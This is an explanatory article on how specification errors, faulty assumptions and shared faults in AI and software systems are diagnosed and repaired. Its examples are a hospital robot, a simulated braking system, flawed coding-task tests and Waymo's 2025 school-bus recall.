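# Specification errors and shared faults in AI systems: how they are diagnosed and corrected

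## What specification errors and shared faults are

A specification error is a mistake in what developers tell a system to do. They leave something out, say the wrong thing or write conflicting rules, and the system can then fail while following its instructions exactly. An implementation fault is a mistake in the software that makes it depart from correct instructions. Either becomes a shared fault if many systems contain it, because they will all fail under the same conditions.

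These problems are older than AI. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, the software engineer Michael Jackson saw good reason to think that most serious software failures have causes other than a program departing from its specification. Requirements engineering is the discipline of studying those other causes and working out what people need from a system and what the system must do to provide it. Its vocabulary fits AI systems fairly well, although much of what a trained model must do is not written down anywhere.

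### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

A requirement is something people want to be true in the world once the system is running. A specification is what the system itself must do to bring that about. Domain assumptions connect the two: they are the things developers take to be true of the world in which the system will run. Jackson and Pamela Zave, then both at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out the relation in the 1990s. Requirements engineers write it like this:

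D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". If the assumptions D hold and the system meets the specification S, the requirements R come out true.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, took a zoo turnstile as their example. The zoo wants nobody to get in without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The turnstile's computer cannot act on that directly. It has no sensor for entries and no way to make anyone insert a coin. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Facts about the turnstile fill the gap. A visitor has to push before entering, so entries never exceed pushes. A locked barrier does not move. Hydraulic damping keeps at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. The developers can therefore aim for

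entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

where the mechanism guarantees the first inequality and the software has to guarantee the second. The specification follows: whenever pushes have caught up with coins, lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds and keep it locked until another coin drops.

Now suppose the damping wears out and a second visitor can push after 400 milliseconds. The software still locks at 700 milliseconds, as specified, and somebody gets in free. S still holds, but D is now false, so R fails.

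van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives a case with higher stakes. An Airbus A320 had a serious incident while landing in the rain at Warsaw, and the braking logic may have rested on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. A plane that aquaplanes moves without turning its wheels. Van Lamsweerde's own worked example is a car that releases its handbrake when engine speed rises, on the theory that the driver wants to set off. Air conditioning raises engine speed too, so on a hot day the brake may release with nobody intending to go anywhere. In both cases the reasoning from assumptions to specification was valid, and one of the assumptions was false.

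An assumption can also hold in one place and fail in another. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, imagines a password lock that works well in an office but fails in a care home, where residents forget their passwords and share them. To judge whether a system is any good, Easterbrook proposes checking whether the program meets its specification, whether the specification would satisfy the requirements given the assumptions, whether the developers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant facts about the world. A computer could in principle carry out the first check, but testing a program against its specification doesn't show whether the developers missed a requirement or a fact about the world.

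### One late delivery, four possible causes

In an invented example, a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. The requirement is that each medicine arrives in time for the patient's dose. One afternoon, a porter finds the robot standing still outside Ward 6 with an antibiotic that is half an hour late.

Perhaps the door was shut. The developers had assumed, without writing it down, that ward doors stay open during the day, but that week Ward 6 had begun closing its doors because of an infection. The robot must not push against a closed door, which is a sensible rule, so it met its specification in conditions that its developers had not foreseen. The hospital could fit an opener that the robot can trigger, or the developers could have the robot call the ward. Which of D, S and R to change after a failure is a separate decision.

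Alternatively, the door was open and the requirement was wrong. The hospital had required the robot to hand each medicine only to the nurse who ordered it, and that nurse had gone home at three. The ward staff would have been happy for any authorised nurse to take it. An engineer could study the robot closely without finding this mistake, because it is in what the hospital asked for. Correcting it means talking to the nurses and rewriting the requirement.

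Two rules may also have conflicted. One requires the robot to stop whenever a person is within a metre and a half, and the other forbids it to stop in front of a ward door, where beds need to come through. A visitor was leaning on the wall beside the door, so anything the robot did would break a rule. The software fell back on its programmers' default for unexpected situations and switched off the motors. Each rule would pass a test on its own. The developers have to rank the two or add an exception that lets the robot back away slowly.

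The last possibility is an implementation fault. The specification requires the robot to pause for five seconds after someone crosses its path. A programmer meant to enter 5,000 milliseconds but entered 5,000 seconds, which is 83 minutes. Correcting that one number fixes the fault without changing the specification.

These four afternoons look the same from the corridor, but they need different fixes. Correcting the timer does nothing about a closed door, and ranking the rules does not bring back the absent nurse. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, draws its main distinction between failures in which a system does not comply with its specification and failures in which the specification described the system's function badly. The timer is a failure of the first kind, while the door, the nurse and the clashing rules are failures of the second kind, which more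 testing against the same specification would not have found.

### Where a trained model's specification is

An engineer could read all of the robot's rules in a document, but a system that uses machine learning has no such complete document. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies D, S ⊨ R to learned systems and counts the training data, the learned model, its decision thresholds and the surrounding control logic as parts of S. If the hospital robot has to recognise drip stands, the developers supply labelled pictures instead of a written description. If none of the pictures shows a drip stand from behind, the specification has a gap that a reader could not identify as a missing sentence.

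A language model gets its specification in stages. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into probabilities for the next word. In the first stage of training, a program goes through an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each word that actually came next. Rudner and Toner (2021) describe this target as a proxy in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Developers want sensible responses to any request but cannot write a formula for that, so they settle for the formula for predicting the next word.

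Later stages use a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely and others less. In the standard version, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the score. Some companies also write long documents of principles and have models grade outputs against them. Developers then run evaluations, repeatable tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. The choice of tests is also part of the specification, since developers are unlikely to correct behaviour that no test measures.

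A flawed proxy can go unnoticed for months. Rudner and Toner describe a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, most of them men. The tool learned to mark down résumés that mentioned, for example, a women's chess club. It did well at finding people who resembled earlier hires, which was the task its developers had actually set.

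Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed until the next update. Developers who build a product on the model add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. To serve many people, the company loads copies of the same parameters onto many machines, and routing software sends each request to one of them. The model computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Separate code then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A mistake in routing or token selection can spoil the answers even when the training and the prompt haven't changed, and the user sees only the bad answer.

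System prompts often leave out requirements. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and wrote prompts that each stated only half of the requirements for a task. In 41.1% of cases, the models, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, still satisfied an unstated requirement almost every time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Newer models probably fill in more. But a developer who relies on this depends on behaviour that someone else trained into the model, and that behaviour can change. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts to other versions of a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement did not solve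 the problem either, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew.

Written principles can conflict just as the robot's rules did. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and gave them to twelve models. They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. All five models broke the rules on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where the five disagreed sharply with one another. In some of these cases, the rules directly contradicted each other. If a request might be dangerous or might be honest research, answering it breaks a safety rule and refusing it breaks the rule to assume good intentions. The graders were themselves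 language models and agreed with one another only moderately, which could mean that the rules are ambiguous or that the graders are poor. Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and mostly blame the rules.

A human programmer who receives contradictory instructions may ask which one to follow. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that an AI system may instead build something plausible without resolving the contradiction. This claim is not based on measurement, but it explains why cheap automatic programming would make careful specifications more valuable.

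### The same fault in 1,000 robots

Suppose the robot sells well and 1,000 of them now run the same software. If each one broke down at random on one day in a hundred, about ten would be out of action on a typical day and the other 990 could cover for them. The mistyped timer works differently. Every robot has it, and every robot stalls for 83 minutes whenever someone crosses its path. If the trigger were a date that the software handles badly, all 1,000 would stop on the same morning and there would be nothing left to cover with. (The consolation is that one correction repairs all 1,000.)

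The simplest way for AI systems to share a fault is to be identical copies. A popular language model is an extreme case, because it uses the same parameters to produce answers for all its users.

Systems that are not copies of each other can still share a component. A rival manufacturer might write its own navigation software but license the same door-recognition model, copy the same open-source code or train on the same pictures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that when many decision systems use the same underlying model or training data, they reject the same people. Shared data may matter even when no company copies from another. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared how four families of language models handle features of the world's writing systems, and found that all four leaned the same way on the same features.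 The families come from different companies, but all were trained on text from the web.

A third manufacturer might write all its own code, take its own pictures, and still build a robot that drives into glass doors, because glass is hard for any camera to detect. Its robot would have the same fault as the others because it faces the same difficulty, even though the systems have no parts in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company or with the same architecture make more of the same mistakes, and that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when they share neither. Strong models would show this pattern if they had all mastered the easy questions and were left with the same hard ones, but overlapping training text would also produce it.

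*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports results with the same ambiguity. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Possible explanations include shared web text, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture. Some of the correlation also comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors.

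The routes are worth trying to tell apart because they call for different repairs. The manufacturer can update identical copies all at once. A faulty common part has to be replaced in every product that contains it, and some of the companies involved may not know they have it. For glass doors there is no faulty part to replace, and the robots need a different kind of sensor.

### From noticing a failure to watching the repair

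Bennaceur and colleagues describe correction as a loop in which developers identify a failure, analyse it, mitigate it and assess the system again, repeating the process if something new turns up. Real cases are easier to follow if the loop is divided into smaller steps: noticing, reproducing, locating, repairing, checking, releasing and watching.

People notice failures through complaints, automatic monitoring or evaluations, then try to reproduce them. For the robot, this means running the same software version in the same corridor with a visitor beside the door. Language model failures are harder to reproduce because the code that picks each token usually involves chance. The same prompt may produce nine good answers and one bad one, so engineers have to run it many times and compare failure rates.

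Engineers locate the cause by changing one thing at a time. They might open the door to see whether the robot moves, then test separately whether sending the visitor away makes it move. In an ablation, they do this systematically, removing one part of the system after another to see which removal makes the effect disappear. It also helps to ask early whether the software met its specification. If it did, the implementation is not at fault, and they can examine the rules, the assumptions and the requirements instead.

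If the problem began with an update, the quickest relief is often a rollback to the earlier version. This gives engineers time to work on a proper repair, but it doesn't explain the failure, and it would not have opened the door of Ward 6. Engineers check a repair against the original failure and against everything that worked before, because repairs can cause regressions, in which something that used to work gets worse. Ordinary updates can also cause regressions. Yang and colleagues found that moving from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version made it 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt did not ask for it.

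In a staged rollout, the manufacturer installs the repair on, for example, ten robots, then a hundred, then the rest. This is the main protection against turning a repair into a new shared fault, but it works only if someone monitors the first ten and the conditions that trigger the fault occur during that time. A fault that appears only on 29 February will pass through almost any staged rollout. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the release and cover the assumptions as well as the software, since a hospital can change a ward's doors without telling the manufacturer.

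Some developers then publish a postmortem, an account of the failure, its cause and the repair. Outsiders often depend on it, because only the developer has the logs and the earlier versions of the software. But the developer is also responsible for the failure, which is a reason to compare the postmortem with what users reported at the time.

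## A simulated braking system tested for missing assumptions

The hospital learned about the closed door when an antibiotic arrived late. Developers can look for missing assumptions earlier by running their software in a simulator and varying the conditions until it fails. Bennaceur and colleagues did this with a small automatic braking system, using a method called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail). In this method, a failure is evidence that the domain assumptions, the specification or the requirement needs to change, and most of the work is finding out which.

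### The car and the scenario grammar

The braking system has a detector and a controller. The detector is YOLOv5, a neural network trained on a large public collection of labelled photographs. It examines camera images and gives each pedestrian it finds a confidence score. The controller follows fixed rules and brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance. The requirement is that the car avoids hitting pedestrians. One domain assumption is that the camera can see any pedestrian who is there.

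To search for situations that break the requirement, the team wrote a grammar. It gives rules for assembling scenarios, much as the grammar of a language gives rules for assembling sentences:

⟨scenario⟩ ::= ⟨actor⟩ ⟨environment⟩ ⟨behaviour⟩

The actor might be an adult or a child, in bright or dark clothes. The environment might be clear or foggy, and the behaviour might be crossing from the left or from the right. Choosing an actor, an environment and a behaviour gives a complete scenario, such as a child in dark clothes crossing from left to right in fog. The team wrote the traffic scenes in a language that Fremont, Kim and colleagues presented in *Scenic*. A programmer uses the language to describe a range of situations, and the computer draws examples from that range.

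An evolutionary search program then generates a batch of scenarios and runs them in CARLA, a driving simulator. Scenarios score points if the car collides, brakes late or brakes for no reason, and the program builds the next batch from the high scorers. Because every scenario comes from the grammar, engineers can trace a failure back to the choices that produced it.

### Which crashes count

A search that rewards crashes will find some that no software could prevent, such as when a pedestrian appears one metre in front of a fast car. Bennaceur and colleagues therefore analysed a failure only if the car broke the requirement and the scenario was physically plausible and within the intended conditions of use. They judged that a real car might well encounter 50% fog, but treated extreme fog as a sign that nobody had properly specified the conditions in which the system was supposed to work.

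Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, automated this kind of filter for motorway driving. (Bennaceur is a co-author of that paper too.) They trained a second car to provoke crashes, and rewarded it fully only if it had left the car under test a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. For two cars in the same lane, with the default braking strength of 5 m/s², the safe distance in metres is

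(v_f² − v_l²) / 10 + 0.2 v_f + 5

where v_f is the speed of the following car and v_l the speed of the leading car, both in metres per second. Suppose the car under test is doing 30 m/s and the other car pulls in ahead of it at 20 m/s. The safe distance is 50 + 6 + 5 = 61 metres. If the other car left 70 metres and there was still a crash, the car under test has a weakness. If it left 40 metres, the software discards the crash as the other car's fault. The full method found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained adversary found alone, and a clustering program sorted about 200 failures per tested system into about 12 patterns.

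The 0.2 in the formula is the assumed reaction time in seconds, which Humeniuk and colleagues chose to replace the zero in an earlier model. If they had chosen half a second, the safe distance in this example would have been 70 metres, and some crashes counted as "valid" would have been discarded even though the driving was the same. So a filter like this is necessary, but it can also contain a mistaken assumption.

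### From failures to obstacles

The braking experiments began with 25 runs in fixed weather, with different pedestrians, clothes, directions and places. Detection was unreliable for both adults and children. The team then varied a few factors at a time. With weather and clothing held constant, the car detected adults fairly steadily, but it never detected children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The team next tested two distances and two crossing directions, with 15 runs per combination for each type of pedestrian. At short distance the car failed with an adult as well, possibly because the adult blended into background clutter. When the clothing varied, the car braked late for at least one adult in bright clothes. In 50% fog, with only five runs per pedestrian type, the detector missed the children every time and sometimes detected the adults late.

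Some of this may be due to the simulator, because the detector learned from photographs and CARLA shows it computer graphics. The detector struggles with computer-generated children, but it may do better or worse with real ones, and these runs cannot show which.

The team sorted the failures by hand into three groups: small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background, and poor visibility. Each group became an obstacle, which in requirements engineering is a condition that prevents a goal from coming true. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, give the formal definition. A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G, given what the engineers know about the domain (Dom), if

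O, Dom ⊨ ¬G  and  O, Dom ⊭ false

The first part means that the goal fails whenever O holds. The second part requires O to be possible. For example, a driver ignoring a stop signal is an obstacle to the goal that trains stop at signals, because drivers sometimes ignore them.

Sorting failures this way shows engineers where to start. Fog undermines the assumption that the camera can see the pedestrian, so they should examine that assumption. When the detector misses a child in plain view on a clear day, the assumption holds and the conditions are well within the intended range. That failure points to the specification, and in particular to the training pictures, which may have contained too few small figures.

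### Attempts at a repair

The team first tried a larger version of the detector. Its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but it took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62, and the car still braked too late at short distances. Bennaceur and colleagues blame the late braking on the extra processing time. That explanation seems weak, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in 1.6 milliseconds.

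Retraining the small detector on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians worked much better. In the scenarios that had failed before, the collision rate fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather. In fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100%. A smaller attempt with 50 labelled failures raised confidence by less than 5% and did not fix the problem.

If the team retested fog with the original five runs per type, a car that failed 45% of the time would still have had about a one in twenty chance of passing all five. The 1,000 examples came from a dataset made with CARLA, so the detector may have learned what children look like in this simulator, and nobody has shown that the car would stop for a real child.

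The last technical repair changed the controller but not the detector. The car now began to brake gently at 30% confidence and braked fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or two in 25 runs, and the failures with brightly dressed adults disappeared. The repair required no retraining and would also help with other pedestrians whom the detector recognises with low confidence. However, it probably makes the car brake more often for shadows and litter bins. An earlier adjustment of the detector and its thresholds had reduced missed children but increased needless braking. The results for the cautious controller include no count of false alarms.

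### Changing the car, the requirement or the conditions

Retraining the detector and softening the brakes both changed the system but kept the requirement. The team could also have changed the requirement or restricted the conditions in which the system may operate. In the notation D, S ⊨ R, these three kinds of change replace S, R and D respectively. Long before REAL, *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 1998) had proposed removing obstacles by transforming goals, requirements and assumptions.

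Changing the system should usually come first, because people outside the company then keep the protection the requirement was meant to give them. But it can be expensive and can replace one failure with another, as happened with the needless braking.

Refining the requirement makes sense if the original asked for something impossible or left out something important. No car can avoid every collision with a person who jumps out from behind a van. A better requirement might set the distance beyond which the car must always stop for a pedestrian, and what it must do at shorter distances. Bennaceur and colleagues added graded braking guarantees like this, but they also included thresholds for the detector's confidence in their refined requirements. In Jackson and Zave's terms, these thresholds belong in the specification, because a confidence score exists only inside the machine. If the requirement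 were to brake whenever the detector's confidence reached 85%, a car whose detector never reached that level for children would satisfy it even if the car never braked for them.

The remaining response is to narrow the driving system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may operate. A car that does not drive in dense fog is safer than one that tries and fails, and narrowing the domain can be quick, which matters while a real repair is months away. Bennaceur and colleagues wrote explicit visibility limits into their operational design domain.

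But narrowing the conditions a system is meant for is also the easiest way to remove a failure from the results. In logic, anything can be proved from false assumptions. A company that assumes there are never pedestrians on the road can show that a car without brakes meets the requirement. More plausibly, it could declare that its car is for streets without children. Every failed scenario involving a child would then be invalid and not be counted, even though there would still be children on the streets.

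Whether narrowing is honest depends mostly on whether the limit is enforced. The limit is real if the car can measure visibility and won't set off in fog, or pulls over safely when fog comes down. If the limit exists only in a document, the car will still drive into fog and fail, though the company can blame someone else. The simulated system contains only a detector and a brake, and neither measures fog, so enforcing the limit would mean changing the system to add a part that does. No limit could plausibly rule out children on ordinary streets, so for them the detector has to improve.

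### A patient sent to a full hospital

Simulator runs test only a sample of the possible sequences of events, whereas an older approach checks every sequence that a written model of the system allows. *Automated Support For Diagnosis and Repair*, an article on combining this kind of checking with machine learning, describes an example based on the London ambulance service. The goal was for an incident to be resolved some time after an ambulance attends. This requires the nearest hospital to admit the injured patient and to have what the patient needs. The original analysis had not considered that the nearest hospital might have no free bed.

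A model checker, a program that searches a formal description for violations of a property, found the gap. In its counterexample, an ambulance takes the patient to the nearest hospital, the hospital lacks the resources, and the incident is never resolved. Engineers or the software then supply a "witness", a sequence in which everything goes as intended. A learning program looks for a change to the description that rules out the counterexample but still allows the witness. Here it replaced the original goal with one that sends patients to a nearby hospital with available resources. The cycle repeats until the checker finds no more violations.

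Sometimes the learning program finds several possible changes, and a person has to choose. In another example from the article, a train's doors could open while it was moving. The program proposed allowing the doors to open only if the train has stopped or, alternatively, only if it is not accelerating. An engineer should choose the first, because the second would still let the doors open on a train travelling at a steady 100 km/h. If the engineer chose the second, the next round of checking might reject it.

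The hospital repair also adds a new assumption. Sending patients to a hospital with a free bed works only if the dispatcher knows which hospitals have one. If that information is an hour old, the patient may still end up in a corridor. A later round of checking could find this problem only if the model included the age of the information.

Few approaches work better than this one for a system that engineers can describe in logic. It repaired a specification for part of a nuclear plant's safety system, with five goals and 29 basic propositions, in 11 rounds of about 88 seconds each. Alrajeh and colleagues used a related technique on the ambulance service and found all the obstacles that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, as well as others. One of these was the wrong allocation of ambulances, which the inquiry into the service's real failures had also identified. Such a method would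 suit the braking controller but not the detector. Bennaceur and colleagues had to run the detector to see how it behaved, because nobody can define in logic which arrangements of pixels show a child.

### Checking without knowing the right answer

A simulator reports collisions, but many mistakes are less obvious. If a car slows from 40 to 31 km/h when it detects a pedestrian, testers may not know whether it should have slowed to 28 instead. They call this the oracle problem, which means they have no dependable source of correct answers to compare the program's output with.

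Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed testing a program by checking how its answers relate to one another. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In a large network, it is hard to tell whether the program's answer is the shortest route. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A. Testers can compare the program's answers for both directions without knowing the true distance, and if they differ, the program contains a fault.

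The same method works for braking. Suppose a simulated car passes a lamp post at 40 km/h on an empty street. The tester repeats the run with a child standing in the road ahead. Whatever the ideal speed is, it should now be lower, so if the car passes the lamp post at 40 km/h again, something is wrong. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses relations of this kind, including one in which adding a pedestrian in front of the car should reduce its speed. Other relations require something to stay the same. If the tester changes the child's coat from grey to yellow, the car should brake at nearly the same point.

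Changing the coat's colour is a realistic test. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how the industry tests driving software, reported that clothing colours can cause a system to miss a pedestrian partly or completely, for instance when they blend into the background. But a car that ignores children in both grey and yellow coats also passes the test, as the original detector in the REAL experiment might well have done. Passing shows only that the two answers are consistent, and both can still be wrong, so testers also need to check a relation such as "add a child and the car slows down".

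Relations can also be too strict or false. One relation in the 2025 driving paper is that a car should slow down if the weather changes from sunny to rainy, which makes little sense for a car already moving slowly through a car park. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) found that requiring exactly equal detections before and after a change causes many false alarms, because the detected positions drift slightly. For language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 967 violations, of which only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was that the altered input no longer meant what the tester intended. Tests with this rate of real faults are still useful if they take few resources to run, but someone has to check the violations before repairing anything.

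### When the tests are wrong

Tests are part of the specification too, and they can be wrong. For example, a car that never moves would get a perfect score on a braking test that counts only collisions.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Requirements Interact*, measured how often this happens in machine-written programming tasks. Each task in their project, CodeSpecWeave, has existing code, a written request for a change, and tests that decide whether a solution passes. They intended the tasks for training coding models, with the test results as the reward signal, so a test that accepted wrong solutions would encourage models to write more of them.

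Several models attempted the tasks, and a language-model review agent compared what each solution did with the request and the test results. The tests lacked a check if a solution passed despite breaking a stated requirement, and they demanded something the request had not asked for if a sound solution failed. Of 3,067 candidate tasks, 2,267 (73.9%) had at least one of these flaws.

| What the review found | Tasks | Share |
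|---|---|---|
| Tests pass wrong solutions only | 1,548 | 50.5% |
| Tests reject right solutions only | 426 | 13.9% |
| Tests do both | 293 | 9.6% |
| No flaw observed | 800 | 26.1% |

The figure does not apply to software tests in general. An AI agent wrote these tasks so that their requirements depended on one another. The candidates were drafts, which the team later filtered and repaired. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was both writer and reviewer, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes or objected to tests that were fine.

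Tests can miss faults that arise when requirements interact. One coding model changed Iroha, a blockchain project, so that transactions could combine signatures from different sources. The request also said that changing a copy of the system's state must not change the original. The new code combined the signatures correctly, but adding a signature through the copy also changed the original. The project's tests caught this, but tests that checked combining and copying separately could easily have missed it.

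Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) also found, in *TestSuiteBench*, that missing checks were the main weakness of test suites written by coding agents. They gave the agents detailed specifications for 165 applications, asked for complete test suites, and ran the suites on versions of each application that violated a single requirement. The best agent ran Claude Opus 5. Correct programs passed 96.1% of its tests, but its suites caught only 55.5% of the planted violations. For example, one application had to accept several file paths in a single command, and a faulty version ignored the second path. A weaker agent's test supplied only one path, so the faulty version passed.

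### Factors that nobody listed

The search in the braking experiment could only combine what its grammar contained, and the reported runs covered pedestrian size, clothing, distance, direction and weather. A longer search would have produced more children in fog, but no dogs, cyclists or people falling over in the road. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their published code can already generate pets and running pedestrians. No real drivers, pedestrians or safety engineers took part in the evaluation, although they are the people most likely to know what is missing.

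The formal method has the same limit. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that a set of obstacles is complete only relative to the known facts about the domain. If the domain model leaves out hospital beds, for example, the method cannot identify a bed shortage as an obstacle.

A search can occasionally suggest a factor it wasn't set up to test. The short-distance runs were supposed to test distance and direction, but the car's failure to detect an adult in those runs led the team to suspect background clutter and look more closely at contrast. This was possible because the simulated street happened to contain clutter. A run without a dog can't show how the car responds to dogs, so someone has to add a dog to the grammar, either because they thought of it or because a car has already encountered one.

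## Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars had rules for school buses, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while children were getting on or off. Waymo found that two of its rules could conflict and sent a correction to the whole fleet. Cars continued to pass stopped buses after that, at least one of them for a different reason.

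When an American school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and an arm with a stop sign swings out from its side. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop if the road has two lanes and no median, as Blad reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). In Texas, drivers must then wait until the bus starts moving.

### A rule about keeping out of the way

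In December 2025 Waymo explained the problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had to stay still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. They also had to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. Both rules are sensible, but they can conflict, which a human driver would probably never notice.

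Suppose a car has stopped facing a school bus on a narrow street. The part of its software that predicts the movements of nearby road users predicts that the bus is about to pull out. The car now appears to be in the way, so the second rule applies and the car drives on past the stop arm. The prediction might be right, because a bus that has just let off its last child is about to leave, but the car still has to wait.

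The rule about priority vehicles predated the problem. According to Waymo, the cars began to behave like this only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo had installed it widely by mid-September. The hospital robot had a similar conflict between stopping near people and keeping a doorway clear, but the conflict in Waymo's software did no known harm until engineers changed a third part of the software. Engineers testing the new prediction method would presumably have checked its accuracy, and it could have passed that test easily.

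The repair ranked the rules so that keeping out of the way no longer took precedence over staying still for a school bus. This suggests a specification error. If Waymo's internal documents already gave staying still priority in all cases, the fault was in the implementation instead, but the company has not published those documents.

The recall covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect because they all ran the affected software. A car would pass a stopped school bus only if it encountered one and its software classified the bus as being in the way. Most of the fleet's encounters with buses evidently ended without trouble.

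### From the first known event to the hotfix

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a ticket, and the company found the event through its own monitoring.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It paused, drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued along the full length of the other side. A television station broadcast a video of it, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It is unclear whether this was Waymo's "first known event", because the recall report names no city and the two descriptions differ slightly.

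The Atlanta video also led the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review footage from its own bus cameras. Its drivers had reported no problems with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By October the district had found 12 violations. On 29 October it asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in fines and fix the problem, as NewsNation reported in *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

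By then Waymo's engineers were studying a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and in October they found the conflict between the rules. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal schedule. The company installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 2 December a more senior safety board decided on a recall, and Waymo filed the report on 10 December.

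The hotfix corrected the ranking. Waymo could perhaps have stopped the behaviour sooner by rolling the fleet back to the release before 20 August, but that would have left the conflict in place for a later change to expose.

While Waymo installed the hotfix in stages, cars that did not yet have it went on carrying passengers. On 5 November, the day the first cars received it, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district about its software updates. The district understood the letter to mean that the updates were in place. Its cameras then recorded five more violations by 14 November. In one, a student had just crossed in front of a car and was still in the road when the car drove off. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".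 The five violations cannot show that, because they all happened before Waymo had finished installing the hotfix. But the district had no way of knowing which cars still lacked it.

### Which incidents the fault explains

The recall report links 12 citations to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November. By mid-November, Austin had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded six, for a total of 25. Either about half of these had another cause or Waymo did not count them.

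Some of the violations happened too early for the faulty release to have caused them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* dates the earliest of Atlanta's six cases to May 2025, three months before the release existed. Austin's videos begin with the school year on 19 August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, but most of the fleet did not have the release until about four weeks later.

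| Period | Incidents on record | Could the recalled fault be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| May to 19 August 2025 | The earliest in Atlanta | No, because the release did not exist |
| 20 August to mid-September | Possibly some in Austin | Only in cars that already had the release |
| Mid-September to 4 November | Most of those in Austin that Waymo could link to the fault | Yes |
| 5 to 17 November | Five in Austin, one in Atlanta | Yes, in cars waiting for the hotfix |
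| After 17 November | At least seven in Austin | Not if the hotfix works as described |

The videos also show more than one kind of mistake. NewsNation describes cars that stopped briefly and then went around the bus, which fits the recall report. Others drove past the first of a bus's two stop arms and braked abruptly beside the bus before reaching the second. These cars seem to have recognised the bus or its signals too late, which ranking two rules would not fix.

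Waymo's own account of the Atlanta event supports the same explanation. In October a spokesperson told ConsumerAffairs, for *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, the failure resembles the fog case in the braking experiment, where the developers had assumed that the camera could capture what mattered. The conflict between the rules might also have contributed, but a car that has not detected the signals would not stay stopped for them, whichever rule ranks higher.

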